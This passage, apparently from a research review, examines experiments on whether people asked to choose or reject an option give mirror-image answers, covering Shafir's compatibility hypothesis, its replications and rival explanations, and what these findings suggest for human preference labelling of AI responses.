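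The same pattern appeared in financial decisions, including some with real money at stake, and rejecting also led to more rational decisions about mobile phone plans. In two further studies, Sokolova and Krishna tired participants mentally or encouraged them to rely on their feelings. Rejecters then decided much as choosers did, which suggests that deliberation had caused the difference.

If deliberation leads rejecters to make fewer mistakes, the sums should move in the opposite direction from the one noisy rejection predicts. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and 20% of choosers but only 5% of rejecters answer backwards. Then 68% choose A and 23% reject it, for a sum of 91%. Chen's slopes go against this prediction. The two findings may still be compatible, because her participants often misread the question, while Sokolova and Krishna's tasks measured how much a description swayed people.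 People may well answer a reject question with more care once they have understood it.

Laran and Wilcox (2011), in *Choice, Rejection, and Elaboration on Preference-Inconsistent Alternatives*, also found that rejecters took longer, but they argue that rejecters give the extra thought to the option that doesn't suit their existing preference, while choosers concentrate on the one that does. Rejecters are checking whether to discard the less suitable option, and they may keep it if it has appealing features.

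In one experiment, 163 students either chose or rejected one of two apartments. One cost $850 a month but was far from nightlife, and the other cost $940 and was close to it. Students normally leaned towards the livelier apartment. Of those asked to choose, 75.6% chose it, and of those asked to reject, 69.4% rejected it, which adds up to 145%. Other students first unscrambled sentences containing words such as "bargain" and "frugal", which made them lean towards the cheaper apartment. In this group, 63.9% chose the cheaper apartment and 64.0% rejected it, which adds up to 128%.

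Those sums are larger than any in Shafir's experiments, and the winner changed both times. Accentuation cannot change the winner. Noise could do so only if most rejecters answered backwards, and the results look suspiciously as if they did. Among students who had not seen the money words, 76% of choosers chose the livelier apartment and 69% of rejecters rejected it. Among those who had seen them, 64% of choosers chose the cheaper apartment and 64% of rejecters rejected it. People who overlooked the word "reject" would have produced similar figures. However, when Laran and Wilcox asked students what they had considered, rejecters recalled more features that went against their usual preference and fewer that suited it. Simple misreading would not explain that difference.

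### Telling the explanations apart

In the table below, the first two prediction columns give the enriched option's sum when at least one option is reasonably good. The last column gives the sum for the less bad of two options that have only weaknesses. The deliberation row assumes that more thought leads to fewer mistakes.

| Explanation | Enriched option better overall | Enriched option worse overall | Both options bad |
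|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | above 100% | above 100% | below 100% |
| Accentuation | above 100% | below 100% | above 100% |
| Noisy rejection | above 100% | below 100% | above 100% |
| Match between question and options | above 100% | below 100% | below 100% |
| More deliberation when rejecting | below 100% | above 100% | below 100% |
| Attention to the less favoured option | above 100% | below 100% | below 100% |

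Most of Shafir's problems fall in the first column of predictions, where compatibility, accentuation and noise all predict that the choice and rejection rates sum to more than 100%. The decisive test between compatibility and its two main rivals is an enriched option that is less attractive overall. If S = 2 and W = 3, compatibility with weights of 1.2 and 0.8 predicts that 50% choose the option and 88% reject it, for a sum of 138%. Accentuation with a multiplier of 1.5 predicts a sum of 91%, and noisy rejection with one backwards answer in ten predicts a sum of 95%.

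Some existing evidence bears on this test, and most of it goes against compatibility. Chen sorted her problems into thirds by how attractive the enriched option was. The average sums were 94% for the least attractive third, 98% for the middle and 104% for the most attractive. Compatibility predicts more than 100% in all three. She also cites a 2002 study by Colombo, Nicotra and Marino that used only problems in which most people disliked the enriched option. Its results favoured accentuation, though it had only 34 or 36 people per condition.

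Ganzach goes further and argues that no experiment built on Shafir's design supports compatibility over accentuation, because Shafir's enriched options were the more attractive ones. He overlooks the one exception, the unpopular council candidate. The shares of people choosing and rejecting that candidate still added up to more than 100%, as compatibility predicts and accentuation does not. Ganzach calls for an experiment that uses less attractive enriched options and is preregistered, meaning the researchers fix their predictions and analysis in advance.

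Even that experiment could mislead if it used only one level of enrichment. Ganzach regards compatibility and accentuation as separate processes that can operate together, and when the enriched option is unattractive, they have opposite effects on the sum of the choice and rejection rates. With S = 2 and W = 3, compatibility weights of just 1.04 and 0.96 exactly cancel an accentuation multiplier of 1.5. Then 23% choose the option and 77% reject it, so the rates sum to 100%, as they would if the question had no effect.

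A better design would make the option more enriched while keeping its overall disadvantage fixed. If S rises to 5 and W to 6, the disadvantage is still 1, but the same weights give a sum of 111%. Accentuation or noise alone would leave the sum unchanged, so a rise would be evidence for compatibility.

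## Has the finding been replicated?

The finding has been only partly replicated. Most of Shafir's problems no longer give the 1993 result when researchers rerun them almost word for word, and one gives the opposite. Yet answers to choose and reject questions still often fail to mirror each other, and two updated versions of the custody problem have reproduced the original pattern. Psychologists now disagree more about which direction to expect the mismatch to take than about whether it occurs.

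### The custody problem in many countries

In *Many labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) retested 28 published findings with new participants. Other researchers reviewed their methods, which they then fixed in advance. They used only one of Shafir's eight problems, the custody case, which 7,901 people in many countries answered.

Of the people who awarded custody, 45.5% gave it to Parent B, the enriched parent, and of those who denied it, 47.6% denied it to Parent B. The two figures sum to 93%, compared with 119% in 1993. The effect is small (d = −0.13), but with so many participants the sum is about six standard errors below 100%, so chance is a poor explanation. Ganzach points out that only three of the 28 replications found an effect in the opposite direction to the original, and that this one's was by far the largest of the three.

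Compatibility predicts a sum above 100% for an enriched option, so the result counts against it. Ganzach attributes the result to accentuation, but that explanation fits the data poorly. Across the two questions, 49% of people favoured Parent B, so there was almost no overall preference for the choose question to magnify. The majority preference also reversed between the questions, which accentuation cannot produce. Most people asked to award custody chose Parent A, while 52.4% of those asked to deny it denied it to Parent A, leaving the child with Parent B. Both majorities are too large to be due to chance in groups of nearly 4,000.

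Shafir replied in *The workings of choosing and rejecting* (2018). Chandrashekar and colleagues list his objections: the team had tested one of eight problems, the meaning of the parents' features might have changed since 1993, and the team had always shown the parents in the same order, whereas he had varied it.

The order in which the parents are listed could account for the whole result. If people lean slightly towards whichever option they read first, whatever the question, then Parent A, who comes first in the printed problem, gets more awards and more denials, and Parent B gets fewer of both. A lean of 3.5 percentage points on each question would lower Parent B's sum from 100% to 93%. When Chandrashekar and colleagues later ran the same problem with the order varied, Parent B's sum was 102%.

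Shafir's reply also explained that he built his problems by making an enriched option that people would choose, then adding weaknesses so that people would reject it too. This helps explain why his enriched options were nearly always the popular ones. He accepted that compatibility and accentuation probably both influence such decisions.

### All eight problems again

Chandrashekar and colleagues planned their replication before they knew of the one by Klein and colleagues. They preregistered the study and recruited 1,026 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, assigning 514 to choose and 512 to reject. Everyone answered all eight problems in random order and, after each decision, rated both options from 0 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

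The percentages below are for the enriched option. With groups of this size, the standard error of each sum is about 3 points.

| Problem | Chose it | Rejected it | Sum | Sum in 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8% | 119% |
| Vacation | 44.4% | 51.4% | 95.8% | 115% |
| College course | 54.5% | 40.6% | 95.1% | 110% |
| Lottery, larger prizes | 81.7% | 31.3% | 113.0% | 125% |
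| Lottery, smaller prizes | 85.2% | 33.4% | 118.6% | 117% |
| Ice cream | 56.4% | 46.9% | 103.3% | 117% |
| Council candidate | 9.3% | 70.9% | 80.2% | 113% |
| Three lotteries (corrected) | 68.1% | 43.6% | 111.7% | 117% |

The two-lottery problems reproduced Shafir's result. The custody, vacation, course and ice-cream problems showed no reliable departure from 100%, and the candidate problem showed the reverse of Shafir's result. Chandrashekar and colleagues also counted the three-lottery problem as a reversal, for a total of two successes, two reversals and four null results. The average effect was d = −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), compared with 0.38 for the original.

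The three-lottery reversal comes from how rejections were counted. The enriched lottery's reported shares were 68.1% of the choices and 21.8% of the rejections, which add up to 89.9%. But each person asked to reject gave up two lotteries, and the 21.8% is a share of all those rejections. Even a lottery that everybody rejected would therefore receive only 50%, so Shafir's figure of 56% must measure something else.

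The benchmark for the 89.9% should also be below 100%. If rejecters had the same preferences as choosers, the 31.9% who did not want the enriched lottery would each reject it once. Since each rejecter gave up two lotteries, that would be 16% of all rejections, for a sum of 84%, which is lower than the observed sum. Counted per person, 43.6% of rejecters gave up the enriched lottery, and the sum is 111.7%, nearly four standard errors above 100%. Ganzach suggests that the problem failed to replicate because three options demand more effort than two, but it did replicate when rejections are counted per person.

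After the correction, three results go in Shafir's direction, one goes against it and four show no clear effect. Recalculating the three-lottery problem raises the average effect from −0.01 to about 0.05, still far below 0.38. The average is a poor summary because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. In the candidate problem, for example, the question moved the sum by 20 points.

Chandrashekar and colleagues classed their study as a "very close replication", but they changed the vacation problem and the spacing of the problems as well as the participants. Their vacation problem did not ask rejecters to imagine already holding reservations, as the 1993 version had, which would have weakened any effect of giving up something they already had. The crowd workers also answered the problems one after another, whereas the Princeton students had answered unrelated questions in between.

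### Popular and unpopular options

Chandrashekar and colleagues next tested whether the effect of the question depends on how attractive the enriched option is overall. They used the 7,182 answers to the seven two-option problems. Like Wedell, they measured attractiveness by the option's average support across the two questions. Writing that average as a fraction P, their regression gives

choosers: log-odds of preferring the enriched option = −3.59 + 6.97 × P

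rejecters: log-odds of preferring the enriched option = −1.47 + 3.02 × P

The published table labels the two groups the other way round, but only the labeling used here reproduces the percentages above. An option's overall popularity therefore affects choosers more than twice as strongly as rejecters. At P = 0.7, the equations predict that 78% choose the enriched option and 34% reject it, a sum of about 113%. At P = 0.3, they predict 18% and 64%, a sum of 82%. The two lines cross at P = 0.54, where the options are almost equally popular.

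Accentuation predicts this pattern, and the statistical evidence for it is very strong. But the 7,182 answers cover only seven problems, and in four of them P lies between 0.46 and 0.57, so the slopes depend mostly on the other three, the two lotteries and the candidate. The result held when Chandrashekar and colleagues allowed the effect of the question to vary between problems, but seven is a small number of problems for estimating that variation.

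Because P comes from the same answers that the regression predicts, another version of the regression used each person's own ratings instead. For each additional point by which someone rated the enriched option above the other, the log-odds of preferring it rose by 1.01 for choosers and 0.50 for rejecters. But people gave the ratings after deciding and may have adjusted them to fit the decision.

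Noisy rejection fits the data about as well. If choosers make no mistakes and one rejecter in four rejects the option they meant to keep, the sums should be 118% for the smaller-prize lottery (119% observed), 116% for the larger-prize lottery (113% observed) and 80% for the candidate (80% observed). The same error rate predicts 102% for custody, 97% for the vacation and 103% for ice cream, all within two points of the results. The prediction is clearly off only for the college course, where it is 102% and the observed sum was 95%.

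One in four is a high error rate, about twice what Chen found on her practice question. But some of the answers are hard to explain except as errors. The enriched lottery with smaller prizes offered a 60% chance of $100 and a 40% chance of losing $5, worth $58 on average. The alternative was a 20% chance of $50, worth $10. A third of the rejecters gave up the $58 lottery, and it's hard to believe that a possible $5 loss deterred them all.

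Ganzach thinks the crowd workers were less motivated than Princeton students and probably had weaker verbal skills, which would make answers to the harder question noisier. Chandrashekar and colleagues found that excluding people who failed attention checks, or who admitted to not taking the survey seriously, did not change the results. Those checks could not show whether a person had noticed the words "give up". Everyone rated both options after deciding, so the released data allow a better check. An analyst could count the rejecters who gave up the option they then rated higher, and see whether the same people did it repeatedly.

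The reject question changed what people picked but hardly changed how they rated the enriched options a moment later. Choosers' and rejecters' average ratings of these options differed by at most 0.1 on the six-point scale. For the smaller-prize lottery, the averages were 3.48 and 3.39. If raters of AI responses behaved the same way, flipped "worse" labels would misstate opinions that a plain rating could recover. Chandrashekar and colleagues caution that a rating is not a precise test of compatibility, since a person who rates an option is neither choosing nor rejecting it.

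Compatibility predicts the results in this dataset poorly. Where the options are about equally popular, accentuation and noise predict sums near 100% and compatibility predicts more, but the four such problems average 99%. The candidate problem is worse for compatibility, because in 1993 it was the one result that accentuation could not explain. Perhaps bragging and secret tax returns now matter less to voters. If the candidate's strengths and weaknesses had both become milder, the excess over 100% would have shrunk, but that alone would not produce a 20-point deficit for the more enriched candidate.

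### Updating the custody problem

Shafir's second objection in 2018 was that the features had changed meaning. Shafir and Cheek tested this by asking 172 crowd workers, then another 164, to rate how good or bad various attributes are in a parent in a custody case, on a scale from −5 to 5 with 0 as neutral.

Parent A is supposed to be neutral but turned out to be rather appealing. Average income scored 1.24, average working hours 2.03, reasonable rapport with the child 2.42 and a relatively stable social life 2.62. Parent B's close relationship with the child scored above 4, but only one of the supposed weaknesses, work-related travel, was clearly negative, at −1.85. Minor health problems and an extremely active social life were close to neutral. Opinions of travel may have changed more than once. People rated it neutral in late 2017, and Shafir and Cheek suggest that the pandemic and the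 shift to remote work made it unattractive again by 2022.

Compatibility predicts that B's sum exceeds 100% only when S + W is positive, where S is Parent B's lead in strengths and W is its excess of weaknesses. This assumes that strengths gain as much weight in choosing as weaknesses gain in rejecting. Accentuation instead magnifies the overall advantage, S − W. The table estimates both quantities by adding up the ratings. If people rated a feature in both surveys, it uses the later ratings.

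| Custody problem | S | W | S + W | S − W | Observed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | −2.68 | 2.29 | −0.39 | −4.97 | 102% |
| New version 1 | 7.71 | 2.74 | 10.45 | 4.97 | 128% |
| New version 2 | 4.07 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 2.50 | 119% |

The observed sum for the original features comes from Chandrashekar and colleagues. With today's ratings, S + W is about zero for that problem, so compatibility itself predicts a sum of roughly 100%. This is a defence of Shafir's hypothesis, at least for the custody case. The totals are crude because they give every feature equal importance. They put Parent A well ahead overall, yet the crowd workers slightly preferred Parent B, presumably because a very close relationship with the child counts for more than the other features.

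Shafir and Cheek wrote the two new versions to restore the contrast. In version 1, they replaced almost all the features. Parent A is not great at telling jokes, has mild dietary restrictions and did not finish college, among other features that people rated as nearly neutral. Parent B has light working hours, an above-average income and a fairly close relationship with the child, but has a couple of drinks almost every night and isn't very strict about household rules. Version 2 keeps all five of Parent B's original features and makes Parent A less appealing, mainly by replacing the good rapport, the stable social life and the average working hours.

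They preregistered both studies and recruited 600 people for each through Prolific, a site for research participants. After excluding people who failed an attention check or did not confirm that they had answered seriously, they had 552 and 564 participants. In version 1, 71% awarded custody to Parent B and 57% denied it, a sum of 128%. In version 2, the figures were 67% and 52%, a sum of 119%. On the effect-size scale that Chandrashekar and colleagues used, these are about d = 0.59 and d = 0.38, compared with 0.39 for the original custody problem.

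Parent B is the same in version 2 and the unchanged problem, so the changes to Parent A may explain the rise from 102% to 119%. But the two studies also used different recruitment sites and exclusions, which could also have contributed. Shafir and Cheek mention that they reran the unchanged problem in 2021 and failed to get the 1993 result, which makes it less likely that the replicators' own failure to get it was due to their sample or procedure.

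### Do the new versions favour compatibility?

The sums alone do not show which explanation is right. Parent B is preferred overall in both new versions, so accentuation and noise also predict that its choice and rejection rates will add up to more than 100%. Shafir and Cheek followed the 1993 design and kept its main weakness, which is that it does not test an enriched option that most people dislike.

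The majorities are more useful, because neither accentuation nor errors can change which option wins unless most people asked to reject an option reject the one they prefer. If 71% choose Parent B, at most 50% should deny B custody, so the two percentages should add up to no more than 121%, but they added up to 128%.

In version 1, 57% of 280 people denied custody to Parent B. That is 2.3 standard errors above an even split, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. In version 2, the majority was 52% of 283, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Pooling the two versions gives 54.5%, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. This is moderate evidence that rejecters weighed the parents differently, and better evidence for compatibility than the original custody problem provided.

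The finding could also be explained by the possibility of shared custody. A juror who denies one parent *sole* custody may not want the other to have it either. Someone worried about nightly drinking might refuse Parent B sole custody and still think B the better parent. The two questions would then be about slightly different decisions, and we could conclude nothing about the weights. A rater who says which of two responses is worse has no such middle option, so this part of the effect, if it exists, might not carry over to AI preference data.

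Ganzach claims that no study of this design favours compatibility. As evidence for accentuation, he cites his own 1995 experiments, those of Chen and Proctor, Klein and colleagues, and Chandrashekar and colleagues, and a 2019 study of food choices by Reijnen and colleagues. His list leaves out the two new custody problems, and version 1 is the clearest exception to his claim. The result from Klein and colleagues doesn't belong on the list if the fixed order of the parents produced it.

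Still, most of the evidence supports Ganzach. The steeper line for choosers has appeared in Wedell's problems, in Chen's and in those of Chandrashekar and colleagues, while far fewer data support compatibility. If both processes operate, as Ganzach thinks, noise may hide compatibility among inattentive participants. That would reconcile the new custody results with the 2021 replication, since Shafir and Cheek removed people who failed their checks. But a mixture of two processes can fit almost any set of sums until someone measures each process separately. Besides testing unattractive enriched options, Ganzach proposes comparing options that differ in attractiveness but not in enrichment. When both options mix good and bad features to the same degree, compatibility predicts little or no effect, while accentuation and noise predict the usual excess for the better option.

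He also observes that the two-lottery problems, which replicated, depend less on culture than the problems about parents, holidays or politicians. The meaning of an amount of money is more stable than that of work-related travel. But the lotteries also had the most lopsided preferences in Shafir's favoured direction, which would produce high sums of choice and rejection rates even if culture were irrelevant.

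### The argument over word-for-word replication

Shafir and Cheek argue from their results that rerunning old materials without checking them can mislead. They compare the custody problem with the celebrity experiment that Downs and Shafir ran in the 1990s. That experiment needed people whom participants knew well, so a repeat today would have to replace some of the names. In their view, a replicator who doesn't make such checks learns only that the old materials no longer work.

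Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, object that nobody could have known this step was necessary. Shafir's 1993 paper reported a single check on its materials, in which at least 85% of 26 people picked the enriched option as having more reasons both for and against it. The paper did not mention ratings of individual features. They add that nobody can show the features changed at all, since the early ratings are lost.

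They are right about the history, but the defence of compatibility does not depend on it. Parent A's features are clearly positive now, so the problem is a poor test now, whether or not it was a good one in 1993. The objection is stronger for the other seven problems, because Shafir and Cheek published no new ratings for them in this exchange.

Chandrashekar and Feldman also complain that such explanations tend to appear only after a replication fails. Their group has completed more than 120 replications of classic studies, using mostly unchanged materials, with a success rate above 60%. One of these replicated a 1997 paper by Shafir, Diamond and Tversky on the money illusion, people's tendency to think in face values and ignore inflation. Its problems used wages and prices from the 1990s, yet three of the four effects were similar to the originals and the fourth was stronger. They also cite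 Many Labs 5, in which researchers revised ten disputed replications to address the original authors' concerns and found nearly the same effect sizes as before the revisions.

This record shows that old materials often still work, but it cannot show that the custody problem still did, and in this case revising the materials did change the result. A journal could avoid much of the dispute by having both sides approve the materials before data collection and then publishing the results whatever they are. Registered reports, which Chandrashekar and Feldman recommend, work this way.

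Chandrashekar and Feldman's most serious complaint is about unpublished results. In 2018 Shafir wrote that he and Cheek could easily produce both the original pattern and the opposite one that Wedell had predicted. In 2024 Shafir and Cheek referred readers to a manuscript, *Further exploring choosing versus rejecting*, for their failed rerun, a revised vacation problem and several new problems. They say its results show that compatibility and accentuation play a role, and that simple response errors play a significant one. Chandrashekar and Feldman ask them to release the materials and data from all of these studies. They also note that Shafir and Cheek did not preregister the cut-offs for counting features as neutral.

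The missing studies affect how much we can rely on the new custody problems. Preregistration prevented Shafir and Cheek from adjusting their analysis after seeing the answers, but they could still have tried several versions of a problem and published the ones that worked. There's no evidence that they did, though a full record would settle the matter. The 57% majority in version 1 would not be convincing if it were the best of several attempts, but the sum of 128% is more than six standard errors above 100% and would be convincing even as the best of many.

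A mismatch can therefore occur, and both sides accept this. The smaller-prize lottery gave a sum of 117% with Princeton students on paper and 119% with crowd workers online nearly three decades later. The direction of the mismatch is much less predictable. Since 2018, sums for enriched options have ranged from 80% to 128%, and the custody problem alone has produced 93%, 102%, 119% and 128%, depending on the features and perhaps on the order of the parents. Nobody has isolated the cause, and many rejecters seem to have answered backwards, which makes any subtler change in weights hard to detect.

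Chandrashekar and Feldman ask what practical use the finding has if researchers must retest the materials for every new time and place. That is a fair question for anyone collecting preference labels. Shafir and Cheek needed two surveys to balance ten short descriptions of parents, but annotators see a new pair of long responses in every comparison, and nobody has rated the strengths and weaknesses of each response beforehand. Without such ratings, a developer can't use compatibility to predict whether a given response will do better under "which is better?" or under "which is worse?". With only the labels, a developer can still predict from either accentuation or noise that flipped "worse" answers will understate the lead of whichever response is ahead.

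## Do human annotators give mirror-image answers when asked which response is better or worse?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to pick the better of two AI responses and others to pick the worse, so the answer is unknown and the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from people who judged AI outputs twice or under different instructions. The rest comes from people who picked the best and worst of other things, including words, old survey records and political candidates.

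Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) come closest to raising the question in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They point out that developers ask raters which response is better, not which is worse, and suggest that this may leave reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses. Their example resembles Shafir's vacation problem, in which people supposedly favor the spot with strong attractions and strong drawbacks when asked to choose one, but also cancel it when asked to cancel one. The data are less clear, since only about half of the people asked to cancel a spot cancelled that one in either the original study or the replication. Christian and colleagues tested reward models, not raters, so their suggestion remains a hypothesis about annotators. It also depends on the answers to the two questions not being mirror images, because mirror-image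 answers would produce the same labels.

### How stable are judgments of AI responses?

People sometimes change their answer when asked the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses side by side on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better.

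A test that asked one person "which is better?" and, days later, "which is worse?" would therefore find many contradictions even if reversing the question had no effect. It would need a control group who answered the same question twice, and only contradictions beyond that group's rate would count. Because the weak preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. This filtering would also hide part of a mismatch between "better" and "worse", since a small change in how much weight people give each quality of a response reverses a close preference more easily than a strong one.

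Ghafouri and colleagues tested changes of wording in a survey of 15 people, who scored AI responses from 1 to 100 and also scored how harmful it would be to answer certain prompts. In each of two pairs, the prompts made the same request in different words. The average harm score differed by 17.7 points between wordings. The difference was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025) but not for the other.

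The survey's figures are inconsistent. The reported spread implies that one pair's average moved by about 26 points, yet only 13% of participants, or two people, changed any score by 15 points or more. Two people could not have moved the average that far, even if both had moved the full length of the scale and everyone else had moved 14 points in the same direction. The survey also used two wordings of a question about an AI response, "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?", but neither reverses the question, and the published effect covers only the harm prompts.

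The larger set of harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed is more useful because it separates individual inconsistency from a shift in the whole group. About 90 annotators rated two versions of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 24% of them changed their rating by more than 30 points. For two versions of a question about finding flaws in software, 22% did so. But the average rating differed by 15 points between the reactor prompts and by only 1 point between the software prompts. Individual ratings were about equally inconsistent in both cases, but they tended to shift in the same direction only for the reactor prompts. The choose-plus-reject sum detects this kind of shared shift. The software prompts were also one of the pairs in the 15-person survey, where both averages moved by much more than 1 point, so chance probably explains much of the survey's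 result.

Instructions can also change how much flaws seem to count. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), some annotators checked AI outputs for a list of errors and scored their overall quality, while others only scored quality. The first group's quality scores correlated more strongly with the errors. Asking which response is worse might direct attention to flaws in the same way, as compatibility predicts. But the second group marked no errors, so their scores had to be compared with errors marked by other people, which would probably lower the correlation even if the checklist didn't affect anyone's judgment.

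### Picking the best and worst of four texts

In best-worst scaling, the same annotator answers both questions at once. The annotator sees several items, usually four, and picks the one with the most of some attribute and the one with the least. For example, if an annotator shown responses A, B, C and D picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C also beat D. The two picks settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C unknown.

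Each item appears in several different sets, and its score is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

The score ranges from −1 to 1. A response that appears in eight sets, and is the best in four and the worst in one, scores 3/8, or about 0.38.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used best-worst scaling to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases are. They also had people rate every term on a nine-point scale, collecting the same total number of answers. To measure reliability, they repeatedly split the answers at random into two halves, scored the terms from each half and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. For positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 for best-worst scaling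 and 0.17 for ratings.

This is good evidence for the method, but it doesn't show that "best" and "worst" answers mirror each other. The formula assumes they do, because it subtracts one count from the other as if both measured the same thing. If annotators gave flaws more weight when picking the worst item, they would do so in both halves of the data, so the correlation would stay high.

Subtracting worst picks from best picks also hides the responses for which the choice of question is most likely to matter. Suppose a detailed response with an error appears in eight sets, and annotators pick it as best in four and worst in the other four, so its score is zero. A bland response that nobody picks as best or worst also scores zero. The separate counts of best and worst picks would distinguish the enriched response from the impoverished one, so a developer who uses this method should keep them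 as well as the score.

In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, Haider, Perschl and Rehbein (2025) used texts from an 1845 survey in which Bavarian foresters described how common various animals were. Seven German-speaking postgraduates each annotated 50 sets of four texts, picking the text in each set that described the rarest animal and the one that described the most abundant. Haider and colleagues measured agreement on each pick separately with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

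Kappa between pairs of human annotators averaged 0.59 for "best" and 0.60 for "worst". (If picks are spread evenly over the four texts, 0.60 means two people agree about 70% of the time.) Agreement was higher for "worst" in three of the five pairs and higher for "best" in the other two. For both picks together, kappa averaged 0.43, which is lower because two people have to match on both. Haider and colleagues remark that the worst text seemed easier to identify, probably because of the particular data. This advantage is clearer in their comparisons between people and GPT-4 than in the human averages, which hardly differ.

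If rejecting were noisier than choosing, annotators would agree less on "worst", and there is no sign of that here. But annotators who have to make both picks are unlikely to overlook the word "worst", and overlooking it was one of the main sources of error in Chen's experiments. Seeing both questions may also encourage people to make their answers consistent, as Downs and Shafir found with opposite adjectives. The annotators were also judging how common an animal was, a factual question on which strengths and weaknesses have little bearing.

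Even if people agreed equally well on the "best" and "worst" picks, the two sets of picks could reflect different rankings. A direct test would estimate one set of scores from the "best" picks and another from the "worst" picks, then check whether they match. Marketing researchers have made such comparisons and found differences, but best-worst studies of text usually report only the combined score. *You are an expert annotator* (Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical dataset, in which people picked the tweets that expressed an emotion most and least intensely, and the dataset's creators subtracted one count from the other.

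### Voting for and against

*Rejection-based choices discourage people from opting out of voting* (Su and Shenhav, 2026) offers a closer test of a single scale. Participants gave their positions on 13 political issues and said how important each was to them. Su and Shenhav then created pairs of imaginary candidates who agreed with each participant to varying degrees, so they could predict which candidate the participant should prefer. They randomly assigned each participant to vote either for the better candidate or against the worse one on 100 ballots, with the option to abstain on any of them.

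After exclusions, the first study had 44 choosers and 47 rejecters. When they voted, choosers picked the candidate closer to their own views 79.0% of the time, and rejecters voted against the more distant candidate 72.7% of the time. Rejecters therefore voted against the closer candidate 27.3% of the time, which makes that candidate's choose-plus-reject sum about 106% (79.0% + 27.3%). Choosers also responded more strongly to differences between the candidates. For the same increase in the predicted gap, the log-odds of a vote in the expected direction rose by 2.75 for choosers and 1.67 for rejecters.

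Accentuation predicts this pattern, but errors would also explain it. If one rejecter in nine answered backwards, 79.0% would fall to 72.7%. Su and Shenhav had excluded the few people who voted against their instructions at least half the time, but that would not remove occasional slips. Rejecters also voted on many pairs of disliked candidates that choosers skipped, so the two percentages cover different mixes of pairs, which may account for some of the difference.

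Su and Shenhav were mainly interested in the abstentions. In the first study, choosers abstained on 82.8% of the least desirable quarter of ballots, compared with 27.6% for rejecters. Abstaining there saved time, because people decided whether to vote before picking a candidate. A second study removed this advantage by offering the two candidates and "no vote" as three options in a single step. The results were similar:

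| Ballots in the second study | Abstained when voting for | Abstained when voting against |
|---|---|---|
| Least desirable quarter | 86.0% | 25.2% |
| Most desirable quarter | 5.5% | 31.6% |
| All ballots | 39.0% | 23.1% |

Su and Shenhav describe the tendency to opt out of bad choices as "eliminated", but only the extra abstention disappeared. Rejecters still abstained on a quarter of the bad pairs, which was close to their rate on all ballots. The table may slightly understate the overall effect because Su and Shenhav excluded everyone who never abstained, which removed more rejecters than choosers.

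The effect also appeared with real candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Su and Shenhav polled self-described Independents about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and later about Kamala Harris and Trump. In the first poll, 33% were undecided about whom to vote for, but only 20% were undecided about whom to vote against. In the second, the figures were 23% and 15%.

### What a "both are bad" button might hide

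Some tools for comparing AI responses have a "both are bad" button, and annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* could mark a pair as having no valid response. The voting studies suggest that some people who use such an option prefer one response but don't want to call it better. A developer who treats their answer as a tie, or drops the pair, loses that preference. At the rates in the second study, 1,000 ballots with two bad candidates would produce about 140 votes if voters were asked which candidate to choose and 750 if they were asked which to reject.

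The missing votes can also bias the result. Su and Shenhav simulated an election in which Blue voters rated their own candidate 4 and the opponent 1, while Red voters rated theirs 6 and 3. Both groups preferred their own candidate by three points, but Blue voters abstained more because they liked neither candidate much. Red could win even when most people preferred Blue. If strict annotators find both responses poor more often than lenient ones do, they could lose influence in the same way.

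One remedy is to ask "which is worse?" only after someone presses the button. If annotators behave like voters, asking it for every pair would lead them to skip more of the good pairs. But with the follow-up, labels for bad pairs would come from a reject question and labels for good pairs from a choose question, so any mismatch between the questions would look like a difference between bad and good responses. A developer could check for this by randomly giving some annotators the follow-up "which is better?" instead.

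Clear instructions might achieve some of the same benefit. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines tell annotators to call a misleading response "better" when the other is completely wrong, which makes clear that "better" is not an endorsement. Voting for a politician feels more like an endorsement, so the reluctance Su and Shenhav measured may well be stronger than any that annotators feel when comparing two chatbot answers.

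### Predictions for three pairs of responses

Nobody has tested compatibility, accentuation or noisy rejection on AI responses, so their predictions have to be inferred. The two-weight model gives definite numbers if the earlier settings still apply: weights of 1.2 and 0.8 for compatibility, a multiplier of 1.5 for accentuation, and one backwards answer in ten for noisy rejection. The table shows the choose-plus-reject sum for the first response named in each row.

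| Pair of responses | Compatibility | Accentuation | Noisy rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed with an error, against bland and correct | 132% | 106% | 102% |
| Clearly better, against clearly worse | 100% | 107% | 108% |
| Less poor, against poorer | 92% | 109% | 105% |

For the detailed response, S = 2 and W = 1.5, so raters lean slightly towards it, as the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study leaned towards long answers with errors. Compatibility then predicts that 77% pick it as better and 55% pick it as worse, a total of 132%. Under accentuation or noise, raters favour it on both questions. Experts might lean the other way, with S = 1.5 and W = 2. The total would still be 132% under compatibility, but 94% under accentuation and 98% under noise. Running the same pair with crowd workers and experts would help to separate compatibility from rival explanations.

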